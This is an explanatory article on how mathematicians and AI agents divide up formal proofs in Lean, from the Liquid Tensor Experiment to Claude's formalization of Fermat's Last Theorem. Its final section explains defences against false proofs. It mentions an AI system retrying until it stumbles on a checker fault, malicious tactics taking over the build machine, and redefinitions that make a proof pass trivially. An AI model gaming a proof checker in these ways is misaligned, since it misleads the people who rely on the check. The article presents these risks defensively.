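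Zhu and colleagues also tested an automatic conversion on that project and four others, which cover Carleson's theorem, Brownian motion, Fermat's Last Theorem and a part of higher category theory called infinity-cosmoi. It worked for most nodes and exposed several errors in the handwritten blueprints. The Carleson blueprint included a theorem that the formal proof never used, because it used a related one instead. The Brownian motion blueprint showed a lemma as unused, although another proof relied on it. Some theorems were already in Mathlib but weren't marked as such. Zhu and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is hard to say how common such errors are.

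LeanArchitect cannot track a node until someone has written a Lean statement for it, so the earliest part of the planning remains manual. It also cannot check whether the explanation beside a theorem matches the formal statement. *Verso Blueprint* (2026), from leanprover, the organisation that hosts Lean's code, takes a similar approach and calculates progress directly from the Lean code.

Zhu and colleagues then tried using a blueprint to divide work between AI systems. They chose a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, which writes f(x + h) as a polynomial in h plus an exact error term. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, drafted a proof and a Lean file of tagged lemmas, each with a `sorry`. A second system, Aristotle, tried to supply the missing proofs. GPT-5 Pro revised the plan around the lemmas that were left, and after another attempt by Aristotle only three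 nodes remained unproved.

The researchers found that some of the lemmas were false as stated. GPT-5 Pro had used Lean's ordinary derivative, which depends on a function's values on both sides of a point, for functions on a closed interval. At an endpoint, only one side lies in the interval. The researchers replaced it with a derivative that uses only points within the interval, then proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

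The experiment covered only one theorem and included no run of the same systems without a blueprint, so it cannot show how much splitting the proof helped. Splitting did let the researchers keep the finished lemmas and concentrate on a few nodes. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the plan had not reliably fixed the cause of the failures, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of unsolved lemmas. A counterexample, like the one that refuted `mul_dvd_of_both`, would have shown which statements needed to change.

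## What volunteer projects achieved

Volunteers had already divided up much harder proofs than that of Taylor's theorem. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem about liquid vector spaces, which he and Dustin Clausen had introduced to make algebraic tools work better in analysis. Their proof of the theorem was so intricate that Scholze suspected nobody else had gone through the details, and he was not completely sure of it himself.

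The project that followed, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, took about eighteen months. Johan Commelin led a group that split the argument into parts in a blueprint and wrote the Lean code, while Scholze answered their questions about the mathematics. They had checked the part he was least sure of by mid-2021, and they finished the rest in July 2022. Strogatz (2022), in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, called the project "kind of a big public relations win" for Lean.

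To settle Scholze's doubts, a referee would have had to follow the whole argument, but the volunteers could work through it one lemma at a time, and Scholze only had to worry about the nodes that still had no Lean proof. The volunteers also needed much more advanced definitions than earlier projects did. Buzzard (2026) points out in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the famous early formalizations, such as that of the four colour theorem, were long proofs about elementary objects, with statements that a first-year undergraduate could understand.

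### Three weeks on a 33-page proof

Tao's project on the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) went much faster. The theorem concerns a set A of binary strings that hardly grows under addition (digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0). If there are at most K times as many sums as members of A, then 2K¹² shifted copies of a subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A, as the PFR project's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* states it. For K = 2 that is 8,192 copies, however large A is.

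By November 15, 2023, Yaël Dillies had set up an outline of the blueprint, and Tao was adding lemmas about entropy to a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proofs. In *Blueprint is starting!*, Tao (2023) invited people to try any of these lemmas and suggested that they announce what they were working on to avoid duplicating work. Massot replied that writing the blueprint and stating lemmas was the best way to encourage people to join in. He warned that some of the statements would be slightly wrong, but said people could fix those later.

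Tao then posted lists of open tasks in the project's chat forum. He gave each task to the first person who asked for it and wrote their name beside it, and anyone who got stuck could hand a task back. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Equational Theories Project* that contributors could take their time because nobody else would claim the same task, but that assigning tasks this way took the organiser a lot of slow manual work.

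The organisers also had to deal with problems unrelated to mathematics. On November 18 the dependency graph disappeared from the website because one node's name contained an apostrophe. Tao renamed the node, and two days later another contributor fixed the software.

On November 20, Commelin guessed from the graph that the project was about half finished. Dillies thought the graph made the early part look bigger than it was, because every small fact about entropy there had its own node. Tao expected the later theorems to be fairly straightforward, since most needed only about half a dozen entropy lemmas and some algebra, but he was still having trouble getting Lean to accept that if three random quantities are jointly independent, any two of them are independent.

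According to Watkins, about thirty people contributed, and the work took around three weeks. Some were computer scientists, and others just enjoyed solving puzzles. It helped that the original paper was only 33 pages long and did not rely much on other papers.

The volunteers lowered the exponent from 12 to 9, the improvement that Gouëzel worked on. They later extended the theorem to other groups in which adding any element to itself a fixed number of times gives zero. They also formalized a weaker version for the integers.

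### Twenty-two million separate questions

Most of the tasks in Tao's project belonged to one chain of reasoning. In September 2024 he launched the Equational Theories Project, whose questions are much less related to each other.

The questions are about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation does not have to obey any other rules. For example, take rock, paper and scissors, and let x ◇ y be the winner, or x if both are the same. The order makes no difference, so this magma obeys the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. But it breaks the associative law, because rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, whereas (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors. This one example proves that the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

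There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications from one law to another. The project aimed to decide, for each pair, whether every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second. You can answer one of these questions without knowing the answer to any other. More than fifty contributors had settled all of them by April 14, 2025, and about 37 percent of the implications are true.

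Earlier online collaborations, called Polymath projects, relied on moderators to review and combine what people wrote. Bolan and colleagues argue that this could never have worked for twenty million statements, so they required the mathematical contributions to be in Lean.

Computers did most of the searching. A single magma that obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694 would refute 3,694,000 implications at once. Contributors had a computer go through every operation on sets of two to four elements, about 4.3 billion of them, and refuted more than 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications with 524 magmas. For the true implications, they relied mainly on automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. Custom programs translated the results into Lean.

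Contributors formalized only 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, about 2.7 percent of the total, because the rest follow from these by three rules. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B does not imply C. Swapping the two sides of the operation throughout both laws does not change whether one implies the other.

Programs outside Lean worked out the rest. Lean has therefore checked the parts, but not the final step of combining them into a full table of answers. The rules are simple enough that a mistake seems unlikely, and Bolan and colleagues think someone could prove the complete result inside Lean. Compiling all 22 million implications as separate theorems would take too long.

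Some false implications are out of reach for a search through finite magmas. Every finite magma that obeys

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

also obeys

x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x.

This fails for infinite magmas. An example is the integers with x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ means y/2 rounded down. The first law always holds, but the right-hand side of the second law is 0 when x = 1.

General methods could still handle many cases like this one, but perhaps two dozen false implications needed constructions of their own. The hardest took several months, as contributors repeatedly revised the blueprint and the Lean code together. The final proof, written by several people, is just over 4,000 lines long. For hard cases, contributors also used theorem provers to find extra assumptions that would simplify the search without ruling out a counterexample. Contributors later studied the same implications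 for finite magmas only and settled all but one implication and its mirror image.

The organisers could not plan all this in a blueprint beforehand, because nobody knew the proofs. Instead, they kept track of which implications were still open and posted tasks on GitHub. Contributors claimed tasks by commenting on them, and a script limited each task to one person at a time. When a proof arrived, the script compiled it and ran further checks, and then a maintainer reviewed it. Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted this system.

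### Fermat's Last Theorem, back to the 1980s

Buzzard estimates that a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. When he applied for funding in 2023, a typical formalization covered a few hundred pages at most, so he promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. This is a bit like formalizing the two 1990s papers that proved the theorem but not the work they cite, although Buzzard is following a more modern proof. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor planned almost all of the route, and a British research council is funding the project until September 2029. Buzzard invited contributors on April 30, 2024, at the project's "grand opening", which was part of a talk called *On the ingredients for Fermat*.

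Lean can accept a reduction of this kind before anyone has formalized the results it relies on, as with the assembly of the n³ − n proof.

Imperial College London's *A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* has a short top-level argument. It starts from a supposed counterexample aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where p is an odd prime, and uses it to build an elliptic curve. The curve gives rise to a Galois representation, which uses matrices to describe certain symmetries of numbers. Every such representation is either reducible or irreducible. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that this one is not reducible, and a theorem of Wiles shows that it is not irreducible, so the counterexample cannot exist.

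Buzzard is allowed to assume Mazur's theorem, which dates from the 1970s, but he has to prove Wiles's. Both nodes were the same shade of blue in the blueprint's graph, so a volunteer could not tell from the colour which theorem needed a proof.

In April 2026, Buzzard reported that he had worked out the reduction on paper, apart from one large theorem that he planned to prove in lectures before anyone formalized it. He was confident of finishing by 2029. He warned that the remaining tasks were quite technical and that human contributors would probably need to be at least PhD students in number theory. Tao's project also uses Lean and a blueprint, but its contributors included puzzle enthusiasts.

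In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a September post on his blog, Buzzard congratulates Anthropic on Claude's complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, based on an older version of the proof. He writes that he still has work to do because he also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. His funding is £1 million over five years.

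### A mistake from the 1960s

*Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) reports that the work unexpectedly exposed problems in some old mathematics, including one concerning divided powers.

Mathematicians often need expressions of the form xⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In many algebraic systems you can't divide by n!, but you can sometimes find elements that behave as these fractions would. In the simplest example, you introduce symbols T⁽¹⁾, T⁽²⁾ and so on, and define T⁽¹⁾ times T⁽¹⁾ to be 2T⁽²⁾. T⁽²⁾ then behaves like T²/2, without any division by 2. These elements, called divided powers, are needed for crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

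At Buzzard's suggestion, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández set out to formalize the theory of divided powers. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) covers the basic definitions and constructions in about 8,000 lines of code. The next step was a more general object, the universal divided power algebra, which Norbert Roby had constructed in the 1960s. Number theorists mostly use this algebra without examining how it is constructed. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), they state that Roby's original construction contained a mistake.

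Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched another proof that avoids the mistake, so the theorem still holds and nothing that relies on it has to change. The summary in their book takes 15 pages, but the full details take more than 100. By December 2025 the formalization had grown by about 10,500 lines, and the hardest part of the construction was still unfinished.

This mistake never cast serious doubt on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard has said that he is 99.9 percent sure of the proof, and he thinks most number theorists are completely sure. But the episode shows how long a faulty argument can stay in the literature when everyone quotes the result and few people need to read the proof.

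### Work that needed trusted people

In all four projects, the people who planned the work had to understand much more of it than the contributors did. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers of the Equational Theories Project to the senior scientists in a large experiment, who make the difficult technical decisions but spend most of their time organising other people's work. The maintainers created the tasks, helped contributors who were stuck, repaired the scripts and reviewed all the code. During the busiest period, the main organiser kept a daily log, because reconstructing the project's history later would have been very tedious.

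The project began with too few maintainers. As a result, contributors developed their own theory of free magmas (the most general magmas) before anyone realised that Mathlib already had one. By then, switching was not worth the effort. Lean did not flag the duplicate theory because it was correct. Bolan and colleagues now recommend putting a team of maintainers in place before a project starts.

Definitions took a lot of expert time in Buzzard's project. He points out that the natural numbers need a couple of lines in Lean, whereas the definition of a Riemannian manifold, a kind of curved space, took many months of thought, experiment and review. He spent most of 2025 working with a handful of collaborators to define a space of automorphic forms, which are central to the proof, and to show that it has finite dimension. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s that the dimension is finite,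 so he could have assumed it, but he wanted some of the proof's main objects in Mathlib, where other people could use them.

Getting finished work into Mathlib is slow too. Of the 8,000 lines in the first paper on divided powers, about 5,000 were in Mathlib when the paper came out. The PFR project later restated six of its main theorems using only Lean and Mathlib, but had to leave out the versions about entropy because Mathlib still had no definition of Shannon entropy. The volunteers had written their own definition in 2023 and used it to prove the theorem in three weeks.

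## AI agents as contributors

Anyone who claims a task from a blueprint can give it to an AI system. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, explains why a mathematician might want to. Proofs in his field, analytic number theory, run to scores of technical pages, and he could not yet even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean. New mathematics also seems to appear faster than people can formalize it, so he expects formal libraries will never catch up without AI.

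He would not rely on an AI system that wrote a hundred papers a day if one of them contained an error, because he would have to read all hundred to find it. He would gladly use a system that produced ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could understand the formal statements.

AI systems soon took on tasks much larger than single lemmas. The start-up Math, Inc. lists formalizations of 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 in September 2025 and about 200,000 in February 2026. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in August 2026.

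### Gauss and the human projects it finished

*Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025) reports that Kontorovich and Tao set a challenge in January 2024 to formalize the strong form of the prime number theorem, which has a much tighter bound on the error in its estimate. Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend had volunteered for tasks in the project. Workshop participants then spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals for a version of the theorem, and Kontorovich added the last step himself.

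In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had completed the strong form in about three weeks. The company counts roughly 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions in the formalization. The volunteers' project had taken about eighteen months, but the comparison is unfair to them because many were learning Lean as they went and Gauss built on their work. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, told Lean users that Gauss had generated four of the files and that three others were adaptations of the volunteers' code.

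People also wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of the informal proofs in it. When Gauss could not prove a lemma, it returned an analysis of the failure. Sometimes the Lean statement or the blueprint was wrong, and sometimes the step was too big. A mathematician then corrected the statement or added intermediate lemmas. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up with its own dependency graph.

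In the discussion that Poiroux opened, Jason Rute counted only about thirty definitions in the code, all basic. He doubted that the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs many more. Rute asked Buzzard how he would feel if Math, Inc. formalized the proof first. Buzzard said he would be "elated", but was unsure how well these systems would handle definitions.

Gauss then finished a second project that people had started, on sphere packing, which asks how densely equal balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions is the E₈ lattice, where the balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing the proof in March 2024, and their team wrote a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean.

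In November 2025, an earlier version of Gauss proved several separate facts for the team. In February 2026, Gauss took five days to prove everything that was left. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) cites the team's estimate that this would otherwise have taken six more months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, working from the original paper without a human blueprint, though it could search the literature.

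*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) is the maintainers' own account of the eight-dimensional case, written with Poiroux, who works at Math, Inc. They call the result a unique achievement and stress that Gauss used their definitions and blueprint directly. The code grew to 80,000 lines before a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. The maintainers found it interesting that generating the proof had been easier than cleaning it up.

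Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated special cases of theorems in Mathlib. Gauss also tended to repeat an argument where a person would have turned it into a lemma. One missing step was to change the path of an integral in the complex plane, and Gauss proved that this was allowed for the particular shapes in Viazovska's argument. The maintainers now want to generalize this result to a broader class of paths. They are still working out how closely the code follows the proof they had planned.

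Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the maintainers started the project to understand her proof better and build a library for later work. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Math, Inc. stopped talking to the maintainers after the early results, so the finished proof surprised them. The maintainers had set aside part of the work for an undergraduate's thesis. Poiroux admitted that in the excitement the company "didn't fully consider the consequences".

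### How Prove2Me divides the work

A blueprint lists what agents need to prove, but they also need a way to combine their proofs. The obvious method, putting all the files in one place and letting each agent replace a `sorry`, does not scale, according to Chen and colleagues, who built the Prove2Me website. A change in one file can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other's work.

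Mathlib's new module system avoids much of the recompilation when only a proof changes, but it doesn't stop agents from interfering with each other. Large projects usually handle this interference by sending every change through human maintainers or a coordinating agent, who then become the bottleneck.

Prove2Me avoids shared files by storing each permanent statement separately from its proofs. Any agent can submit a proof in a file of its own, and a theorem can have several proofs. A proof that uses other theorems on the site, whether proved or still open, is called a proof-sketch. For the assembly of n³ − n, a proof-sketch would look roughly like this, with `solution` as the name that the site requires:

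```lean
import Mathlib
import Theorems.Thm_two_dvd_pair
import Theorems.Thm_three_dvd_triple
import Theorems.Thm_six_dvd_of_both

theorem solution (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  -- the same proof as before
```

Chen and colleagues' main example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about chosen corners of a cube that Huang proved with a short argument about matrices. On a square, where n = 2, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others. That corner has two neighbours among the three, more than the √2 the theorem requires.

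Huang uses a matrix A with a row and a column for each of the cube's 2ⁿ corners. An entry is 1 or −1 if an edge joins the two corners, and 0 otherwise. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ such that A multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. The proof-sketch relies on three main lemmas:

- With Huang's choice of signs, half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
- If you keep only m of a symmetric matrix's N rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (N − m + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of the original. This follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem.
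- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

If you choose m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of the N = 2ⁿ corners, then N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the eigenvalue in that position is √n. The smaller matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

The sketch also imports a small lemma that links the entries of A to the cube's edges. An agent can prove the interlace theorem without any information about cubes, and other projects can then use the theorem.

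An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a disproof, as one did for `gotsman_linial` in this project. Since statements are permanent, the theorem's author could not correct it and had to post a new one, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`.

If everyone posts their own lemmas, two agents may formalize the same lemma in ways that don't fit together, or build on a statement that differs from the source. Prove2Me therefore organizes large projects as missions, each proposed by a human captain. The captain sets milestones, which are important lemmas, usually quoted from the original paper or book and linked to one official formal version. People audit only the goal, definitions and milestones, which the captain can revise until the mission opens. Agents can add as many other lemmas as they like. Contributors earn credit for their proofs and for posting statements that other proofs use.

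Proof-sketches could create a circle like the one between the two false claims about 5 and n³ − n. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate test for circles, but their rule for marking theorems should stop a circle from counting as a proof. A theorem proved by a sketch counts as proved only when everything the sketch imports does, so neither theorem in a circle could be marked proved before the other, and both would stay open.

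Multiple proofs of the same theorem complicate this slightly. Suppose theorem A has a complete proof, someone uses A to prove B, and someone else then uses B to prove A again. Both theorems are true, but anyone who combines the files has to use the original proof of A.

### What a few agents can do

Contributors completed several missions between mid-June and the end of July 2026. Chen and colleagues list four of them alongside an earlier project, in which Gloeckle and colleagues used a centrally organised swarm of agents to formalize a 500-page combinatorics textbook.

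| Work formalized | Lines | Agents | Days | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (swarm) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Paper on exact matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

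Chen and colleagues warn that the reported costs of formalizing a textbook, which fell from $100,000 to $400, are not comparable. The swarm's $100,000 is an estimate of what its model use would cost at metered prices. The other figures are subscription fees of about $200 a month per human contributor, regardless of how much computing the agents used. The projects also differ in difficulty, and the swarm used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5.

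Line count is not a good measure of progress either. Math, Inc. had Gauss shorten its sphere packing code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The table does show that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now produce a formalization of more than 100,000 lines in two weeks.

Anthropic reports a similar result from a small experiment. In three days, its researchers' agents used Prove2Me and three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

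### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University helped build Prove2Me, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A small team started a new run on August 7, 2026, using Prove2Me and a new harness (the software that runs the agents and gives them tools). Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of August 17, and Anthropic announced the result on September 4.

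Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise offered only encouragement and comments on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. They produced around six billion output tokens (pieces of text) with an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

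These figures all come from Anthropic. Buzzard has since compiled the published code and counted more than 13.4 million lines, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the number of tokens, the eleven days or how little the humans contributed.

The agents built on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes 106 files as adapted from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for "regular" prime exponents. Buzzard explains on his blog, Xena, that Claude's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. The regular-prime formalization covers the smaller odd primes, since every odd prime below 37 is regular. For the rest, Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

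The agents often greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, Claude reported that it had finished another step, estimated to take "weeks", in just over two hours, mainly because an earlier proof already contained most of the difficult part.

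The agents mostly checked each other's work by asking whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last evening, for example, one agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude had assumed that if two maps agree after you multiply their outputs by r, the maps agree. On a 12-hour clock this fails for r = 2, because doubling either 1 o'clock or 7 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. It can fail in the same way on the geometric objects in the lemma, and Claude decided to post a correction.

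The objection mainly saved the agents time. Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in them, so they illustrate how the agents worked but don't show how often the agents made mistakes.

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, Claude told the team that the full proof had not yet been checked end to end, because the site had compiled each proof only against the statements it used. The team then recompiled everything as a single Lean project, which would also have exposed any circular reasoning. Independent checking tools later accepted the result.

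### Did the shared graph make the difference?

DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, says the platform made Claude's proof possible. Anthropic also links the success to the switch to Prove2Me. It says the graph helped agents choose what to prove next and work in parallel, and the written descriptions helped them find earlier results. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further and calls the platform the only variable, with the same agents and model before and after the switch.

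Anthropic's account does not support that last claim. Anthropic doesn't say which model made the failed attempts or how long they ran, and the harness changed along with the platform. The successful run could also use the earlier work, which makes up about 7 percent of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated ones. Peng works for Anthropic and helped design Prove2Me, so neither organisation is a neutral judge.

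Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own missions, saying that the results could be due to stronger models or to the platform. They say that separating the two would require running the same model with different harnesses. Nobody has published such a comparison for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Other projects show that agents can do a lot without Prove2Me. Gloeckle and colleagues' swarm used a shared code repository, and Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional sphere packing proof from a paper. But Claude's proof is about a hundred times as long as the swarm's, and agents should lose track of a project more easily as it grows. It seems likely that the agents needed some shared record of what was proved and what was still open, but there is much less reason to think it had to be Prove2Me.

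Working separately also led to a good deal of repetition. Claude listed this as a problem when Anthropic asked, about two weeks after the run, what might keep its proof out of Mathlib. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement from another proof file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude's explanation is that each theorem "was proved in isolation".

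### What Buzzard still has to do

Buzzard considers the result extraordinary as a formalization but thinks it adds essentially nothing to mathematics. He had hardly doubted the theorem, and he thinks Claude's proof faithfully follows the early literature. On Xena, he argues that the result matters for what it shows about AI. He expects that if a group of agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, mathematicians will start formalizing new research as they produce it.

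He hopes this will make refereeing much less painful and reveal what papers assume when they rely on results "known to the experts". He also wants to find out whether he has been right to worry about gaps in the literature on the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory. He told Anthropic in a statement that it would also allow rigorous checks of mathematics written by language models, which currently take people a lot of time and money.

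A year earlier, Buzzard doubted that AI systems could handle definitions. He has since told Anthropic that formalizations by AI are "robust enough to be built upon", citing the many layers of this proof. The agents successfully built on each other's definitions, but that does not mean other mathematicians can easily use them.

Claude's versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles cover only the cases that this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the code before publishing it because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Readers have a written walk-through of the proof, and Anthropic gave Buzzard web pages that make the files easier to explore.

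The code is also hard to maintain. Buzzard found that it takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. In the discussion about Gauss, the Lean developer Kim Morrison had said that AI systems must be able to repair their proofs when Lean and Mathlib change. When Claude's proof moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, about 26 percent of its 29,511 proof files changed, and Anthropic reports that 5,672 needed individual repairs.

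Mathlib would not accept the code in this form, and its reviewers could not read 13 million lines. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, told The Next Web that the library does not currently accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor, and about 3,000 proposed changes are already open. Claude suggested that people should lead the work of adding the missing theory to Mathlib, using Claude's files as a reference without copying them.

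Buzzard still has two other promises to keep, the additions to Mathlib and the guide to the modern proof. He thinks the guide may be the most important part of his project, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

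## Guarding the checker against false proofs

Nobody will read all 13 million lines of Claude's proof, so confidence in it depends mostly on the programs that checked it. A project that accepts work from untrusted contributors still has to trust the kernel, the axioms it permits, the computer that builds the code, and the check that the theorem it received is the one it asked for, because a flaw in any one of these could let a false proof through.

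### Why a successful build is weak evidence

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, two blue check marks appear beside it in the editor. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these are enough for everyday work, where the author wants a valid proof and any errors are honest mistakes. The check marks mean that the theorem follows from what the file and its imports declare, so they appear even if an imported lemma contains a `sorry` or an imported file adds a false axiom.

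The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This is a sensible precaution even without any intent to deceive, because an AI system that keeps trying until something passes could come across a fault in the checker, and its false proof would get the same check marks as a real one.

A successful build is also weak evidence because building a Lean file runs the contributor's code. Contributors can write their own tactics, which are programs. The manual warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions, and that a determined attacker's code can take over the computer, after which no check on that machine can be trusted. Lean also lets authors add notation, so a familiar-looking statement can mean something else in a contributor's file.

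Lean can go wrong outside the kernel even without an attack on the computer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that derived a contradiction by using two of Lean's evaluation methods that gave different answers for the same expression. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

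### Checks that don't rely on the contributor

The easiest defence is to run `#print axioms` on the final theorem. Only Lean's three standard axioms should appear:

- `propext`: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, you can pick one, even if nobody knows how to find it.
- `Quot.sound`: if you make a new type by treating certain objects as the same, those objects become equal in it, as 1 and 13 do on a 12-hour clock.

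The list shows any `sorry` or added axiom, and also whether a proof uses a result that Lean's compiler computed and the kernel did not check. Trail of Bits' false proof used such a result, so a project that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected it.

Naming the permitted axioms and rejecting everything else is safer than looking for suspicious ones. A project that checks its theorems separately also has to permit the statements each one relies on. When Anthropic rechecked Claude's proof, for example, each theorem could use the three standard axioms and the lemmas declared as its dependencies.

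The list is only as reliable as the Lean session that prints it, and the contributor's code may have run in that session. *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package directory, Reservoir, describes a tool that addresses this problem. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, originally wrote comparator for competitions in which AI systems solve mathematical problems.

The project writes a trusted file, called the challenge, that states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The contributor supplies a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. For the theorem about n³ − n, the settings could look like this:

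```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["six_dvd_cube_sub"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator builds the contributor's file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change on the computer. It then exports the definitions and proofs as data, so it can do the remaining checks without running the contributor's code. The project must not have compiled the submission on that machine before, because an earlier build could have altered the challenge file. The project also has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

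The next step is to replay the proof by sending the exported definitions and theorems through the kernel again. This catches any theorem that the contributor's code added to Lean's records without a check. A simpler tool, lean4checker, also replays proofs, but it reads Lean's compiled files and relies on nobody having tampered with their format.

Comparator also checks that the contributor has proved the theorem in the challenge file. It compares the statement and every definition the statement uses. Suppose the project asks for a proof that 3 divides `triple k`, the product of three consecutive integers, and the contributor's file defines `triple k` as 0. The theorem's text is identical and the proof is trivial, but comparator rejects the proof because the definitions differ.

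This protection is weaker when the challenge asks the contributor to supply a definition. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the contributor can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. Every mechanical check passes, so the developers insist that someone or something else also review such answers.

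The last setting, `enable_nanoda`, adds a second kernel. Nanoda is an independent program, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, that checks the same exported proofs. If both kernels have to accept a proof, only one of them needs to be correct.

### The checks on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic applied all these defences to Claude's proof. The team first recompiled every theorem separately, outside Prove2Me. A day later, they built a single Lean project that was set up to fail if the final theorem depended on anything except the three standard axioms.

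They then ran comparator on the files they planned to release. It confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, found no additional axioms, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda also accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster, but it published the changes and says they don't change the rules for accepting a proof.

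Anthropic's announcement says that a comparator matched the statement to Mathlib's statement of the theorem. The more precise account in the technical report is that Claude proved an elementary statement about positive integers, and the same build then derives Mathlib's version from it. This extra step makes little difference to the result, because the kernel checks the derivation too. Readers can ignore the agents' thousands of definitions when deciding what the final theorem claims, because neither version of the statement uses them.

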